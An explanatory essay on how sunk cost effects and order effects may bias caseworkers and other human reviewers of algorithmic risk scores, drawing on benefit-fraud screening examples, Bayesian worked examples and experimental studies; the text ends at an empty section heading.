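# Sunk cost effects and order effects in sequential human review of algorithmic recommendations

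## Reviewing a case in stages: the setting and the standards of judgement

Public agencies, hospitals and lenders often have a computer model score each case while a person makes the decision. The person usually works in stages, reading the file, seeing the score, forming a view, perhaps revising it, and then moving to the next case. The amount of work she has already put into a case and the order in which she sees the documents and the score can change her judgement, though neither should make a difference.

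A sunk cost is money, time or effort that has already been spent and cannot be recovered. The sunk cost effect is a greater tendency to continue a course of action because of what one has already spent on it. An order effect is a difference in final judgement caused only by the sequence in which the same information arrived. It is called primacy when earlier items have more influence and recency when later ones do. Researchers have studied order effects fairly directly in people who work with machine advice. Most of the evidence on sunk costs comes from other tasks, so applying it to algorithmic review requires an extra inference.

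### A caseworker, a file and a score

A caseworker in a benefits office, for example, opens an application with a bank statement and a letter from the applicant's landlord. She reads them, sees a model's estimate of the risk of a serious misstatement, decides whether to pay or investigate, and opens the next file. A file can take her anywhere from ten minutes to half a day.

Real offices work much like this. In 2024–25 the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, to new claimants of Universal Credit, a state benefit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department's public record of the system, a model scores requests for an advance before payment, and the high-risk ones go to an employee who approves or declines them. The employee gets no risk rating and does not know that the model made the referral. DWP also mixes in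 requests from a control group to guard against human bias.

There is good reason to hide the score from staff, because their decisions are used to measure the model's performance. From those decisions, DWP estimates that the model is about three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud risk. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct when a human decision maker goes on to deny payment. If staff could see the score and relied on it, the model would influence those decisions and look more effective than it is.

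The City of Amsterdam was more open about Smart Check, an algorithm it piloted between April and July 2023. Smart Check helped caseworkers judge whether an application for subsistence benefit deserved investigation, and it showed which data had led to the label. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city concluded from the pilot that the system was still not fair and effective. The situation of the caseworker in the example is closer to Amsterdam's than to DWP's, because she sees what the model produced.

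### Four places where bias can enter

The work already done on a case may affect how a caseworker reviews it. Suppose she has spent three hours on a file and concluded that the applicant told the truth, but then has a doubt. The three hours may make her reluctant to change the decision. On another file, similar effort may lead her to search for another hour when there is nothing to find. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, mention sunk cost effects, cognitive dissonance and confirmation bias as reasons earlier research gives for why people find it hard to reverse decisions. Their experiment compared two ways of presenting machine output, but did not vary how much work people had already done.

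The evidence inside the file also comes in an order. The bank statement may look bad and the landlord's letter reassuring, and the caseworker has to read one before the other.

Designers can choose when the reviewer sees the score. In a score-first workflow, she sees it before or while she forms a view. In a judgement-first workflow, she sees it only after recording a provisional judgement. Fogliato and colleagues called these the one-step and two-step workflows and tried both with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. An early score may cause anchoring, in which a value seen earlier pulls a later estimate towards it more than the value's information justifies. It may also lead to automation bias, in which a reviewer relies too much on the machine and so accepts its wrong output or misses what it missed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists,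 uses the standard names for these two kinds of mistake, commission errors and omission errors. A caseworker makes a commission error if she refuses a sound application because the score was high, and an omission error if she passes a false application because no warning appeared.

Finally, reviewers see files in a sequence, and earlier cases, or the decisions on them, can influence how they judge the next case. This is called a carry-over effect. Beliefs about the machine can also carry over. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 participants use one simulated AI system for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with a different accuracy on each task. For every 10 points higher that participants put the system's accuracy at the end of one task, they put it 3 to 4 points higher at the start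 of the next.

These routes are harder to separate in practice than in theory. In a judgement-first workflow, the caseworker sees the score later, after she has done more work and committed herself to an answer. If she then gives the score little weight, the cause might be primacy or the effort behind her first answer. An experiment that compares only the two workflows cannot separate these causes.

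### The standard for order

Calling a judgement biased requires a standard for an unbiased one. For order effects, the usual standard is Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 4 that an application contains a serious misstatement mean one such application for every four sound ones, a probability of 20%. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if there is a misstatement, divided by the probability of seeing it if there is none. Multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

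Suppose the caseworker starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the application is misstated. The bank statement shows a regular payment that the applicant did not declare, and its ratio is 3. The landlord's letter supports the applicant, with a ratio of 1/2. The model's score is high, and high scores are four times as common among misstated applications as among sound ones, so its ratio is 4. The final odds are 1/4 × 3 × 1/2 × 4 = 1.5, which is a probability of 60%. Because the ratios can be multiplied in any order, the final probability is the same whatever order the evidence is reviewed in.

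| Sequence | After one item | After two | After all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, letter, score | 43% | 27% | 60% |
| Statement, score, letter | 43% | 75% | 60% |
| Letter, statement, score | 11% | 27% | 60% |
| Letter, score, statement | 11% | 33% | 60% |
| Score, statement, letter | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Score, letter, statement | 50% | 33% | 60% |

*A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, shows the same mechanism with boxes of balls. A draw from one type of box is always white, and a draw from the other has a 1 in 13 chance of being white, so drawing a white ball multiplies the odds that the box is the first type by 13. If the ball is put back and the next draw from the box is also white, the total factor is 169, because the odds after the first draw are the starting odds for the second.

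The routes in the table differ considerably but reach the same endpoint. After two items, the caseworker's estimate may properly be 27% or 75%, depending on the route. If she habitually closes files at that stage, the order of the papers will decide some outcomes even if she reasons correctly. The standard applies to her judgement after she has considered all the items.

Order independence is also a weaker standard than it may look. Participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues revised their beliefs in the right direction but at roughly half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes. A caseworker who underreacted in a similar way, by using the square root of every likelihood ratio, would end at about 38% in all six sequences. She would misjudge the case but show no order effect.

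The score needs particular care because screens often show it as a probability rather than a likelihood ratio. Suppose the model starts from the same odds of 1 to 4 and has seen neither the statement nor the letter. Its own evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4, which brings the odds to even, so the screen shows 50%. A caseworker who starts from that figure and then weighs the two documents correctly arrives at 60%. A colleague who reads the documents first gets to 27%. If he then adopts the number on the screen, he finishes at 50%, which leaves out the evidence from both documents.

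A version of this problem arises in Jeffrey conditionalization, an extension of Bayes' rule to uncertain evidence, in which an experience sets the probability of some proposition directly to a new value. The handbook chapter *Conditionalization* points out that the result depends on the order of the experiences, whereas the strict rule, for evidence learned with certainty, gives the same result in any order. Suppose one glance at a smudged date leaves a reader 70% sure of it and another leaves her 40% sure. Her final confidence is whichever figure came last. The philosopher Hartry Field proposed describing each experience by the factor by which it changes the odds, which removes the dependence on order. A caseworker can do the equivalent by asking how much more common such a score is among misstated applications than among accurate ones.

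Simply multiplying the likelihood ratios assumes that, once one knows whether there is a misstatement, seeing one item gives no further help in predicting another. Machine scores often break this assumption. DWP's model uses characteristics of the claim, so anyone who read the claim and then saw the score would partly be reading the same information twice. A conditional likelihood ratio corrects for this by measuring what the score adds to the items already seen. Suppose the model's inputs include the bank statement, and the score's ratio, given the statement, is 4/3 instead of 4. The odds become 1/4 × 3 × 1/2 × 4/3 = 1/2, or 33%. If the score comes first, it counts in full, at 4, and the statement counts as 1 because it adds nothing, which again gives 33%. A caseworker who counts both in full would put the probability of a misstatement at 60%.

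Overlap can sometimes strengthen evidence. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, recommends evaluating related items together to guard against double-counting, but it also describes two independent eyewitnesses who tell the same unusual story. Their accounts together can be worth more than the sum of their separate contributions, because two liars would be unlikely to invent the same thing. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) ties order-independence to the condition that neither piece of information revises the other or makes it obsolete. A bank statement that corrects an earlier one fails that condition, so the caseworker should treat the two as a single item.

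The other proviso is that the order of a file can itself be evidence, depending on who arranged it. If a colleague put the bank statement on top because it worried him, the caseworker is right to use that information. People seem to reason this way by default. *Inferring the importance of arguments* reports three studies in which participants expected the most important arguments at particular positions and were most influenced by the arguments there. When the experimenters made that expectation less applicable, the order effects disappeared. So a difference between two orders counts as bias only if the order carried no information, and participants may still believe it does even when an experimenter has shuffled the items at random. The same reasoning applies to the referral itself. Because DWP mixes control-group requests with high-risk ones, an employee cannot conclude from a referral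 alone that something is wrong.

### The standard for past costs

The usual standard for sunk costs is to compare what each option will cost and yield from now on, and to ignore what has already been spent. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, requires officials to exclude sunk costs from appraisals.

The caseworker has spent three hours on a file and closed it. Reopening it would take one more hour. She puts the chance that her decision was wrong at 30%. If it was wrong, reopening the file would correct the error and avoid a loss equivalent to ten hours, counting the appeal, the repayment and the harm to the applicant. Reopening would therefore save an expected 0.3 × 10 = 3 hours and take 1, so she should reopen the file. The three hours already spent don't affect the choice because they are the same in both options. The total is 3 + 1 = 4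 hours if she reopens the file and an expected 3 + 3 = 6 hours if she leaves it closed. If she had spent only thirty minutes, the totals would be 1.5 and 3.5 hours, and the difference would still be 2.

Reopening the case breaks even at an error probability of 10%. This calculation assumes that a second look always catches the mistake. If it catches only half of mistakes, the expected gain falls to 1.5 hours and reopening is still worthwhile, but it is no longer worthwhile if the second look catches fewer than one in three.

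Past work can legitimately affect this calculation by changing the estimates. Three careful hours may be why the chance of error is 5% rather than 30%, in which case the file should stay closed, and good notes may be why a second look takes one hour rather than three. *The Green Book* cautions that using resources already paid for still has an opportunity cost, the value of their next best use. The caseworker's salary for the afternoon is committed whatever she does, but time spent on this file is unavailable for the next. Some philosophers and economists dispute the forward-looking rule itself and hold that past investment can sometimes be a reason to continue.

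### Measuring how far advice moves a judgement

Researchers who study the influence of a score need a number for it, and the most common one is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If the caseworker first puts the risk at 30%, sees a score of 70% and settles on 40%, her weight of advice is (40 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.25, meaning she moved a quarter of the way to the score. A value of 0 means she ignored the score and 1 means she adopted it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) offers one interpretation of the values in between, in which a person averages her own estimate and the advice, weighting each by how precise she thinks it is. A weight of 0.25 then implies that she considers the advice one third as precise as her own estimate, and a weight of 0.5 implies that she considers them equally precise.

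The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero, and small movements can produce extreme values when the two are close. A caseworker who starts at 69%, sees advice of 70% and ends at 66% has a weight of −3, although she moved only three percentage points. Values below 0 mean that someone moved away from the advice, and values above 1 mean that she went past it. Researchers often clip such values to the range from 0 to 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can hide the true size of the effect. They describe an alternative that divides the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the remaining distance to the advice. The result is always between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show the direction of the movement.

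A weight of advice above 1 can also be correct. In the worked example, where the model's evidence did not overlap with the documents, a caseworker who had read both documents put the risk at 27%. She then saw the model's estimate of 50% on the screen, and updating by Bayes' rule raised her estimate to 60%, a weight of advice of about 1.4. The documents and the model had each independently raised the risk above her starting estimate of 20%, so together they justified a higher estimate than either did alone. The right weight therefore depends on what the advice adds to the reviewer's own information.

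Weight of advice also requires an initial estimate, which a score-first workflow never collects. Rosbach and colleagues therefore had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in the same images twice, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with a machine prediction shown. With this design, some of the change between sessions may be ordinary inconsistency. Weight of advice also doesn't distinguish between right and wrong advice, so to measure automation bias they counted what medical researchers call negative consultations, cases in which the machine's wrong answer replaced an expert's correct first answer.

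## The sunk cost effect: experiments, size and explanations

A caseworker who meets the forward-looking standard ignores the three hours she has spent on a file when she decides whether to reopen it. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have tested whether people meet this standard, mostly with money and often in imagined situations. The early experiments found large sunk cost effects. Several later ones, with real stakes or more participants, found small effects or none. Results conflict for time and effort, which are what a caseworker spends.

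### The founding experiments

In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1976, Staw (1974) studied what people do after an investment goes wrong. Business students gave money to one of a company's two divisions, learned how it had performed, and then divided a second sum between the two. Staw varied whether the student was responsible for the first decision and whether it turned out well. Students who felt responsible for a failure put more into the same division than students whose choice had succeeded.

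This is escalation of commitment, which means persisting with a failing course of action for any of several reasons. Sunk cost is one of them, but Staw did not vary the amount already spent. Pride or an honest belief that the division needed money to recover could produce the same pattern. The finding has also been hard to replicate. Singer and Singer (1986) recreated the condition with a responsible manager and bad news, and found no escalation. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021), the 365 participants simply invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose analysis plan was fixed in advance, reports partial support.

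Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, varied past spending directly. They charged the first 60 season-ticket buyers at Ohio University's theatre either the normal $15 or a discounted $13 or $8, in random order. They excluded six people who had bought as couples and counted the ticket stubs of the other 54. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 in the $13 group and 3.29 in the $8 group. Over the last five plays, the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, and the differences were not significant.

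This is weak evidence for such a well-known result. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the early differences were significant only on a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in just the predicted direction. Price had no significant effect over the whole season, and a $7 discount reduced attendance no more than a $2 discount did.

The same authors asked students to imagine that they had paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin, and that they expected to enjoy the Wisconsin trip more. In the scenario, both trips fall on the same weekend, and neither ticket can be returned or sold. Of 61 students, 33 chose the Michigan trip.

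In another scenario, an airline company has spent $10 million on a plane that radar cannot detect. When the project is 90% complete, a rival starts selling a faster and cheaper one. Students imagined they were the company's president, and 41 of 48 said they would spend the remaining 10%. When the company faced the same rival but had spent nothing, only 10 of 60 agreed to an employee's proposal to put $1 million into the plane. Other students estimated the plane's chance of financial success, which averaged 41% with the past spending and 34% without it. Past investment may therefore change what people believe as well as what they do, although Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the higher estimate led to the decision or followed from it.

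### Price as a sign of quality

A high price can also suggest that a thing is good. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025) raise this objection to the theatre experiment in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*. The objection applies even though the discounts were handed out at random, because a buyer who gets $7 off may conclude that the theatre is struggling to fill its seats and stay at home for that reason.

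One of Arkes and Blumer's own results suggests the same thing. They told another group that a radio station was giving them a free ski trip, either to Michigan, worth $100, or to Wisconsin, worth $50. Of the 86 students, 44 (51%) chose Michigan, compared with 54% of the students who had imagined paying. Arkes and Blumer treated the comparison as a test of personal involvement, but it also suggests that many students picked Michigan because a $100 trip sounded better, even though they had been told they would prefer Wisconsin.

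A scenario about frozen dinners avoids the problem that price can be taken as a sign of quality. The student buys one dinner on sale for $3 and an identical one for $5 because a friend is coming to eat. The friend cancels when both are already cooked, and one must be thrown away. Of 89 students, 66 had no preference, 21 would eat the $5 dinner and 2 the $3 dinner. About a quarter of the students still preferred the more expensive dinner, even though the two were identical.

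### Using what one has paid for, and paying to go on

The theatregoers faced what researchers call a utilization decision, because they had paid in full and only had to turn up. The airline president faced a progress decision, because he or she had to spend more before getting anything. A caseworker faces both kinds. Deciding whether to search a file for another hour is a progress decision, because only more work can produce a result. Deciding whether to rely on a conclusion she has already reached is closer to a utilization decision, because the work is done.

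Across about a hundred estimates from research between 1976 and 2013, the average effect of money already spent is 0.50 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people's responses typically differ from one another. The average is 0.58 for utilization decisions and 0.44 for progress decisions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Delay seems to have opposite effects in utilization and progress decisions. In utilization decisions, the sunk cost effect is weaker when more time has passed since the payment, as in the second half of the theatre season. In progress decisions, it is stronger after a long delay, perhaps because people usually keep investing in the meantime. Older people show a smaller effect in utilization decisions. Familiarity with economics makes no reliable difference in either type of decision. This fits Arkes and Blumer's results when they gave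 the ski question to three more groups. In an economics class that had covered sunk costs that semester, 33% of students chose Michigan, compared with 36% of psychology students who had never taken economics.

I would not carry the figure of 0.50 over to case review.

The estimates vary far more than chance would produce, and most come from imagined scenarios. The pool also leaves out studies of time and effort unless the studies gave that time and effort an hourly price.

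### Three explanations

The economist Richard Thaler proposed that people keep a separate mental account for each purchase or project and dislike closing one at a loss. His explanation draws on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's model of how people weigh gains and losses relative to a reference point. In this theory, losses count for more than equal gains (loss aversion), and each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before.

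In an example from Thaler that Arkes and Blumer retell, two friends are deciding whether to go to a football game in a snowstorm. One got his ticket free and the other paid $12. Suppose that losing x dollars feels as bad as 2√x, that the storm is as unpleasant as losing $4, and that the game is worth 4 on the same scale. For the friend with the free ticket, going is worth 4 − 2√4 = 0, the same as staying at home. For the friend who paid, going is worth 4 − 2√(12 + 4) = −4 and staying at home is worth −2√12, or about −6.9. The friend who paid goes, because the storm adds less pain on top of a $12 loss than it would on its own.

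A different motive is self-justification. People carry on because stopping would mean admitting they chose badly, so the effect should depend on who made the original choice. Arkes and Blumer tested this by describing the airline in the third person instead of making the student its president. Approval for finishing the plane fell from 85% to 64%, but in the third-person version it was only 5% when nothing had been spent. Responsibility seems to increase the effect, but most of the effect remains without it.

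Arkes and Blumer favoured the explanation that people dislike waste. Rekar and Perat (2024), in *Effect of Cognitive Reflection on Escalation of Commitment*, describe this as overgeneralising a sensible "waste not" rule to cases where there is nothing left to save. This explanation fits the frozen dinners well, since the student has no bad decision to defend. It also fits a scenario in which a bankrupt competitor offers the owner of a printing company a superior press for $10,000. When the owner had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students said they would buy the press. When the owner had just spent the $200,000 on another press, only 43 of 81 would, and some explained that they already had a good, expensive press.

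Neither scenario distinguishes the waste explanation from mental accounting, because throwing away the $5 dinner also closes the larger account at a loss. Arkes and Blumer quickly dismissed cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which people can ease by thinking better of what they have chosen. They doubted that investors grow fond of failing investments, but their own students rated the plane's prospects higher after money had been spent on it, as one would expect if people need to justify their choices.

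The explanations lead to different predictions when a caseworker takes over a file from a colleague. She has no past choice of her own to defend, but she may still dislike seeing the colleague's work go to waste.

### Why only some prices should matter

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues turn mental accounting into a model that yields an effect at some prices and none at others. A person has paid a price p for access to some activity and now chooses how long, t, to spend on it. The benefit is f(t) and the cost in effort is c(t). Someone who ignores sunk costs maximises

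f(t) − p − c(t)

and p makes no difference, because it is the same for every t. A person with a mental account instead compares f(t) − p, her net result, with a reference point R, such as the result she expected. Every dollar above R counts once. Every dollar short of R counts λ times, where λ is greater than 1. She then sets this against the effort.

Suppose a game pays $2 an hour and the effort of playing for t hours costs t²/2 dollars in total, so after t hours, continuing costs t dollars an hour. Let R = 0 (breaking even) and λ = 2.

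| Entry fee | Hours played | Net earnings |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2 | $3 |
| $3 | 2 | $1 |
| $5 | 2.5 | $0 |
| $7 | 3.5 | $0 |
| $9 | 4 | −$1 |
| $11 | 4 | −$3 |

A player who is ahead stops after two hours, when the effort of continuing begins to outweigh the $2 an hour she earns. A player who is behind values each dollar twice as much and will play for up to four hours. If the fee is below $4, she is ahead by the two-hour mark, so the fee doesn't affect how long she plays. If it is between $4 and $8, she plays until she breaks even, and each extra dollar adds half an hour. Above $8, breaking even is no longer worth the effort, and she stops at four hours regardless of the fee.

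Cutting the fee from $3 to $1 therefore changes nothing, but raising it from $3 to $7 adds an hour and a half. This could explain why experiments with discounts often find no effect. If the model applied to casework, past hours would matter mainly on files that had taken longer than the caseworker expected and that a little more work could still rescue.

### Stricter tests

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues list three field experiments that used discounts and found no sunk cost effect. People who paid more for a water purifier in Zambia did not use it more, and people who paid more for mosquito nets did not use them more either. In the third experiment, 327 students drew their discount on extra tutorials from a closed envelope, so that the discount could not signal quality. Those who paid more did not attend more tutorials.

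Their own online experiment included a price high enough to leave people with a loss. Participants earned $2.75 in a memory game, then paid to enter a second game in which they counted zeros for money and could stop whenever they liked. The ticket cost $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50, and everyone knew before buying that the three prices were equally likely, so the price carried no information about the game. Among 1,806 people, those who paid $2.50 played 1.1 minutes longer than those who paid $0.50, against an overall average of 13.7 minutes. The difference was 0.09 standard deviations and was of borderline significance even on a one-sided test (p = 0.054).

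The researchers set the payoffs so that only the highest price would lengthen play under the model. But the middle price added about 0.6 minutes, roughly half of the total increase. The predicted jump did not appear, although it would have been hard to detect with an effect this small.

They also ran a field experiment on YouTube, where the sunk cost was time. A browser extension let 410 users skip advertisements immediately, after the usual 5 seconds, or after 10 seconds. Over 11,328 videos, the 10-second wait increased the time spent before the video by 6.8 seconds compared with no wait. It did not increase the time people spent watching the video, and for videos under ten minutes the researchers could rule out a gain of more than 2.4 seconds. It made people 5.2 percentage points more likely to leave before the video began.

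Comparing only those who stayed would have been misleading, since people who sit through a longer advertisement probably want the video more. Office records have the same weakness, because files that have taken many hours are often ones that somebody had good reason to keep open.

*Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) reports the clearest positive result with real stakes. Participants counted letters in five blocks of Latin text, with up to a minute for each. Those who did well enough earned a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of $10. The researchers then unexpectedly offered to swap it for a ticket with a 20% chance of the same $10. Of 268 people, 62 (23%) kept the worse ticket.

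Some of the 23% who kept the worse ticket may have done so because of the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more because one owns it. To measure this, Ronayne and colleagues gave the worse ticket to 197 other people for free, and 7% of them refused the swap. Ownership alone therefore accounts for about a third of the 23%. In a third group, which chose between the two tickets without owning either, nobody took the worse one, but that group had only 25 people, too few to rule out a low rate of simple mistakes. People who scored higher on a test of overriding quick but wrong answers were less likely to keep the worse ticket.

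A higher upfront cost can also reduce commitment, as it did in an investment experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), cited by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues. One possible reason is that people set a budget for an activity and cut back once they feel they have spent enough, an explanation Ronayne and colleagues take from earlier work by Chip Heath. A caseworker who allows herself an hour per file might therefore close a difficult one too early.

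### Time and effort instead of money

Dilip Soman argued in 2001 that people are less prone to the sunk cost effect with time than with money, because time cannot be stored or replaced, it is harder to add up, and people rarely keep accounts of it. In *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (2023), Petrov, Chan and colleagues repeated three of Soman's studies with 821 American adults, using a plan that reviewers had accepted before any data were collected.

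In one study, people imagined having spent either more money or more time on a theatre ticket than on a ticket for a rock concert they would enjoy more. In another, people chose between designing a rocket engine and a solar-powered pump for a competition that had included a rocket engine design the year before. Some had already spent money or time on the engine, and others had spent neither.

| Option chosen and past investment | Soman (2001) | Petrov and colleagues |
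|---|---|---|
| Theatre, more money invested | 61.7% | 48.2% |
| Theatre, more time invested | 4.8% | 13.3% |
| Engine, money invested | 55.1% | 31.0% |
| Engine, no money invested | 24.0% | 10.9% |
| Engine, time invested | 20.4% | 34.5% |
| Engine, no time invested | 19.0% | 7.1% |

The ticket study replicated Soman's result, with a smaller gap. In the engine study, time already invested raised the share choosing the engine by 27 percentage points, whereas Soman had found no effect of time. Money already invested raised the share by 20 points, and the difference between the two effects was not significant.

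The engine study is more informative about casework than the ticket study, because only the engine study has a comparison group with no past investment, and because a half-finished design is more like a half-finished file than a concert ticket is. But the investment was still imaginary. Petrov and colleagues excluded about 40% of the people who started, mostly for failing comprehension questions, although including them did not change the conclusions. In the published reviews, collected in Chambers (2023), *Mixed evidence for the hypothesis that sunk cost effects are weaker*, Soman called time more malleable than most other resources, and Christopher Olivola warned that experienced online participants may have seen sunk cost scenarios before.

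Experiments on mental effort come closer to what a reviewer does. In *Sunk-Cost Effects on Purely Behavioral Investments*, Cunha and Caldieraro (2009) had 69 students pick the best of five gadgets by adding up four ratings for each. Half saw the ratings as whole numbers. The other half saw them as fractions such as 32/4 and took about 25 seconds longer. The best gadget scored 31. The students were then shown a new gadget that scored either 32 or 37, and rated how likely they were to switch to it on a scale from 1 to 7. When the new gadget scored 32, the average rating was 5.75 among students who had added whole numbers and 4.50 among those who had added fractions, but effort made no difference when it scored 37.

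A second experiment used real pens, which participants took home. Some participants found all the ratings on one page, and others had to collect them from four pages. When the new pen was only slightly better, 67% of the one-page group switched to it, compared with 27% of the four-page group.

Cunha and Caldieraro explain this by effort justification, a form of self-justification in which people value a result more because they worked for it. Students who had worked harder were more satisfied with their first choice. They argue that mental accounting implies the opposite, because more effort increases the loss in the mental account and should make a better option more tempting. The students may also have doubted their arithmetic, since a one-point lead means less to someone who has just struggled with fractions, but about nine in ten found the best gadget, whichever format they had.

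Otto (2010), in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Behavioral Sunk-Cost Effect*, tried the original task and two other ways of varying effort, and failed each time to reproduce the pattern. Cunha and Caldieraro (2010), in *On the Observability of Purely Behavioral Sunk-Cost Effects*, replied that Otto's harder tasks had not made people significantly more satisfied with their first choice, so there was no added value to keep them from switching. They also reported two new experiments that reproduced the effect. In one, students compared either 4 or 12 chocolate bars, and 71% of those who compared 4 switched to a slightly better bar, while 30% of those who compared 12 did.

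The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any failure can be attributed to the wrong amount of effort. The chocolate result could also arise because a bar that has beaten eleven others seems a safer choice than one that has beaten three. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) say it is still debated whether mental effort produces sunk cost effects reliably, or at all.

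## Whether past investment can be a good reason to continue

Calling the sunk cost effect a bias assumes that past spending is no reason to continue. Economists support this assumption with a short argument:

1. What a person has already spent is the same whichever option she now takes.
2. A rational choice depends only on how the options differ.
3. Therefore, what she has already spent is irrelevant to the choice.

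Arkes and Blumer accept without exception that past investment is not a good reason to continue. They quote a nuclear-industry executive who wanted to start building plants before opponents noticed, because nobody in their right mind would stop the work with a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground. Arkes and Blumer call this irrational. But a version of the executive's reasoning is sound, because finishing a half-built plant costs less than building a new one. That saving is in the future, so it counts under the standard argument.

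In *Sunk Costs*, the philosopher Robert Bass imagines two couples who are halfway to a resort, feel unwell and would now rather spend the weekend at home. The first couple has paid a nonrefundable $100 deposit. The second has paid nothing but started out with $100 less. The couples now have the same money, preferences and expectations, and differ only in whether they paid a deposit. Since the second couple should turn back, the first should too.

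Bass then uses the same method against the second premise. Someone promises to take in a neighbour's mail, falls ill, and finds that the present costs and benefits of doing it are exactly equal. Another person is in the same position but made no promise. The reasoning about the couples implies that the promise should make no difference, which few people would accept. One could answer that the first person would lose her standing as a promise-keeper, so her options do differ from the second person's. But someone else could equally value being a person who honours sunk costs.

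Bass concludes that the standard theory of rational choice is incomplete, but still thinks the couple should go home. One plausible difference is that a promise gives the neighbour a claim, whereas a deposit the resort will keep anyway gives nobody one. If so, some past events matter in themselves, but it doesn't follow that past costs do.

### What past work reveals about the work ahead

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that responding to sunk costs is often rational because of the information they carry, concern for reputation, or limits on money and time. An earlier version of their paper, quoted in the essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, explains that the amount of work already done on an unfinished project helps predict how much more it will need. This doesn't apply if the project has a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of finishing at the next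 step is the same however much work has been done.

Suppose a caseworker is trying to explain a payment into an applicant's account. The table shows her chance of finding the explanation in the next hour in three situations. In the first, the answer is in one of four batches of papers that each take an hour to read. In the second, she is phoning people who might know, and each hour of calls has a 25% chance of success regardless of earlier calls. In the third, half of such payments can never be explained. For the other half, each hour of searching has a 50% chance of finding the explanation.

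| Hours already spent without success | Four batches | Phone calls | Possibly hopeless search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 33% | 25% | 17% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 3 | 100% | 25% | 6% |

If an explanation is worth five hours of work, another hour is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 20%. She should therefore finish the four batches and keep phoning, but give up the possibly hopeless search after one hour. Three hours of past work make it more attractive to continue the batches but less attractive to continue a search that may be hopeless. McAfee and colleagues' point is correct, but it doesn't generally favour persistence.

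It is also consistent with the standard conclusion, because the hours matter here only as evidence of what another hour will achieve. If she knew the chance of success from another source, she could ignore them. A deadline doesn't change the conclusion either. Someone close to a deadline has less time to make up for the effort of starting again, but that depends on the time left, not the time already spent.

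Past investment can also be evidence of reasons a reviewer has forgotten. *Mnemonomics* (2011), by the economists Sandeep Baliga and Jeffrey Ely, traces sunk cost effects to limited memory. A caseworker who returns to a file after a month may not remember why she cleared it. If she sees in the log that she spent three hours on it, she can reasonably infer that she looked at it closely. If she had full notes, she would need the log less.

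### A reputation for reliability

People who abandon a course of action may lose the trust of others. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) tested this in *Staying the Course* with a scenario much like Arkes and Blumer's airline scenario. Among 429 participants, those who read that the chief executive finished the outclassed product rated the executive higher on integrity and benevolence than those who read that the executive stopped. The difference in ability ratings was smaller and not statistically significant. Participants also rated the persistent executive as funnier, so part of the effect may reflect a generally good impression of the executive.

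In a second experiment, 602 observers could send any part of a small bonus to another participant who had supposedly faced the same choice. The experimenters tripled whatever they sent, and the recipient could return some of it. On average, observers sent 60% of the bonus to people who had persisted and 47% to people who had stopped, which Dorison and colleagues report as 29% more. The trust had some basis, because in a third experiment, with 1,589 participants, those who chose to persist returned 35% of the money and those who chose to stop returned 31%.

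These experiments varied whether someone persisted, but not how much that person had already invested, so observers may just have been rewarding consistency. If so, a caseworker could lose as much trust by reversing a view she announced after five minutes as by reversing one she announced after three hours.

Even if trust does depend on the amount spent, losing it is a future consequence of stopping, so the standard argument already counts it as a difference between the options. The argument also allows for using sunk costs to bind oneself. The Prindle Institute (2022) describes someone who buys a concert ticket on Friday because she knows that having paid will make her go on Saturday. Having a good reason to buy the ticket doesn't mean she has a good reason to go on Saturday.

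The philosopher Brian Weatherson (2004), in *Sunk Costs*, compares a reputation for honouring sunk costs to throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. This strategy can work, but it becomes a terrible one if circumstances change. Dorison and colleagues suggest that organisations should let people earn trust by weighing costs and benefits openly, so that stopping doesn't damage their standing. That might not be enough, because participants in the third experiment were just as likely to persist when nobody would see their choice. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have internalised how others would judge them.

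### Wanting earlier efforts not to be in vain

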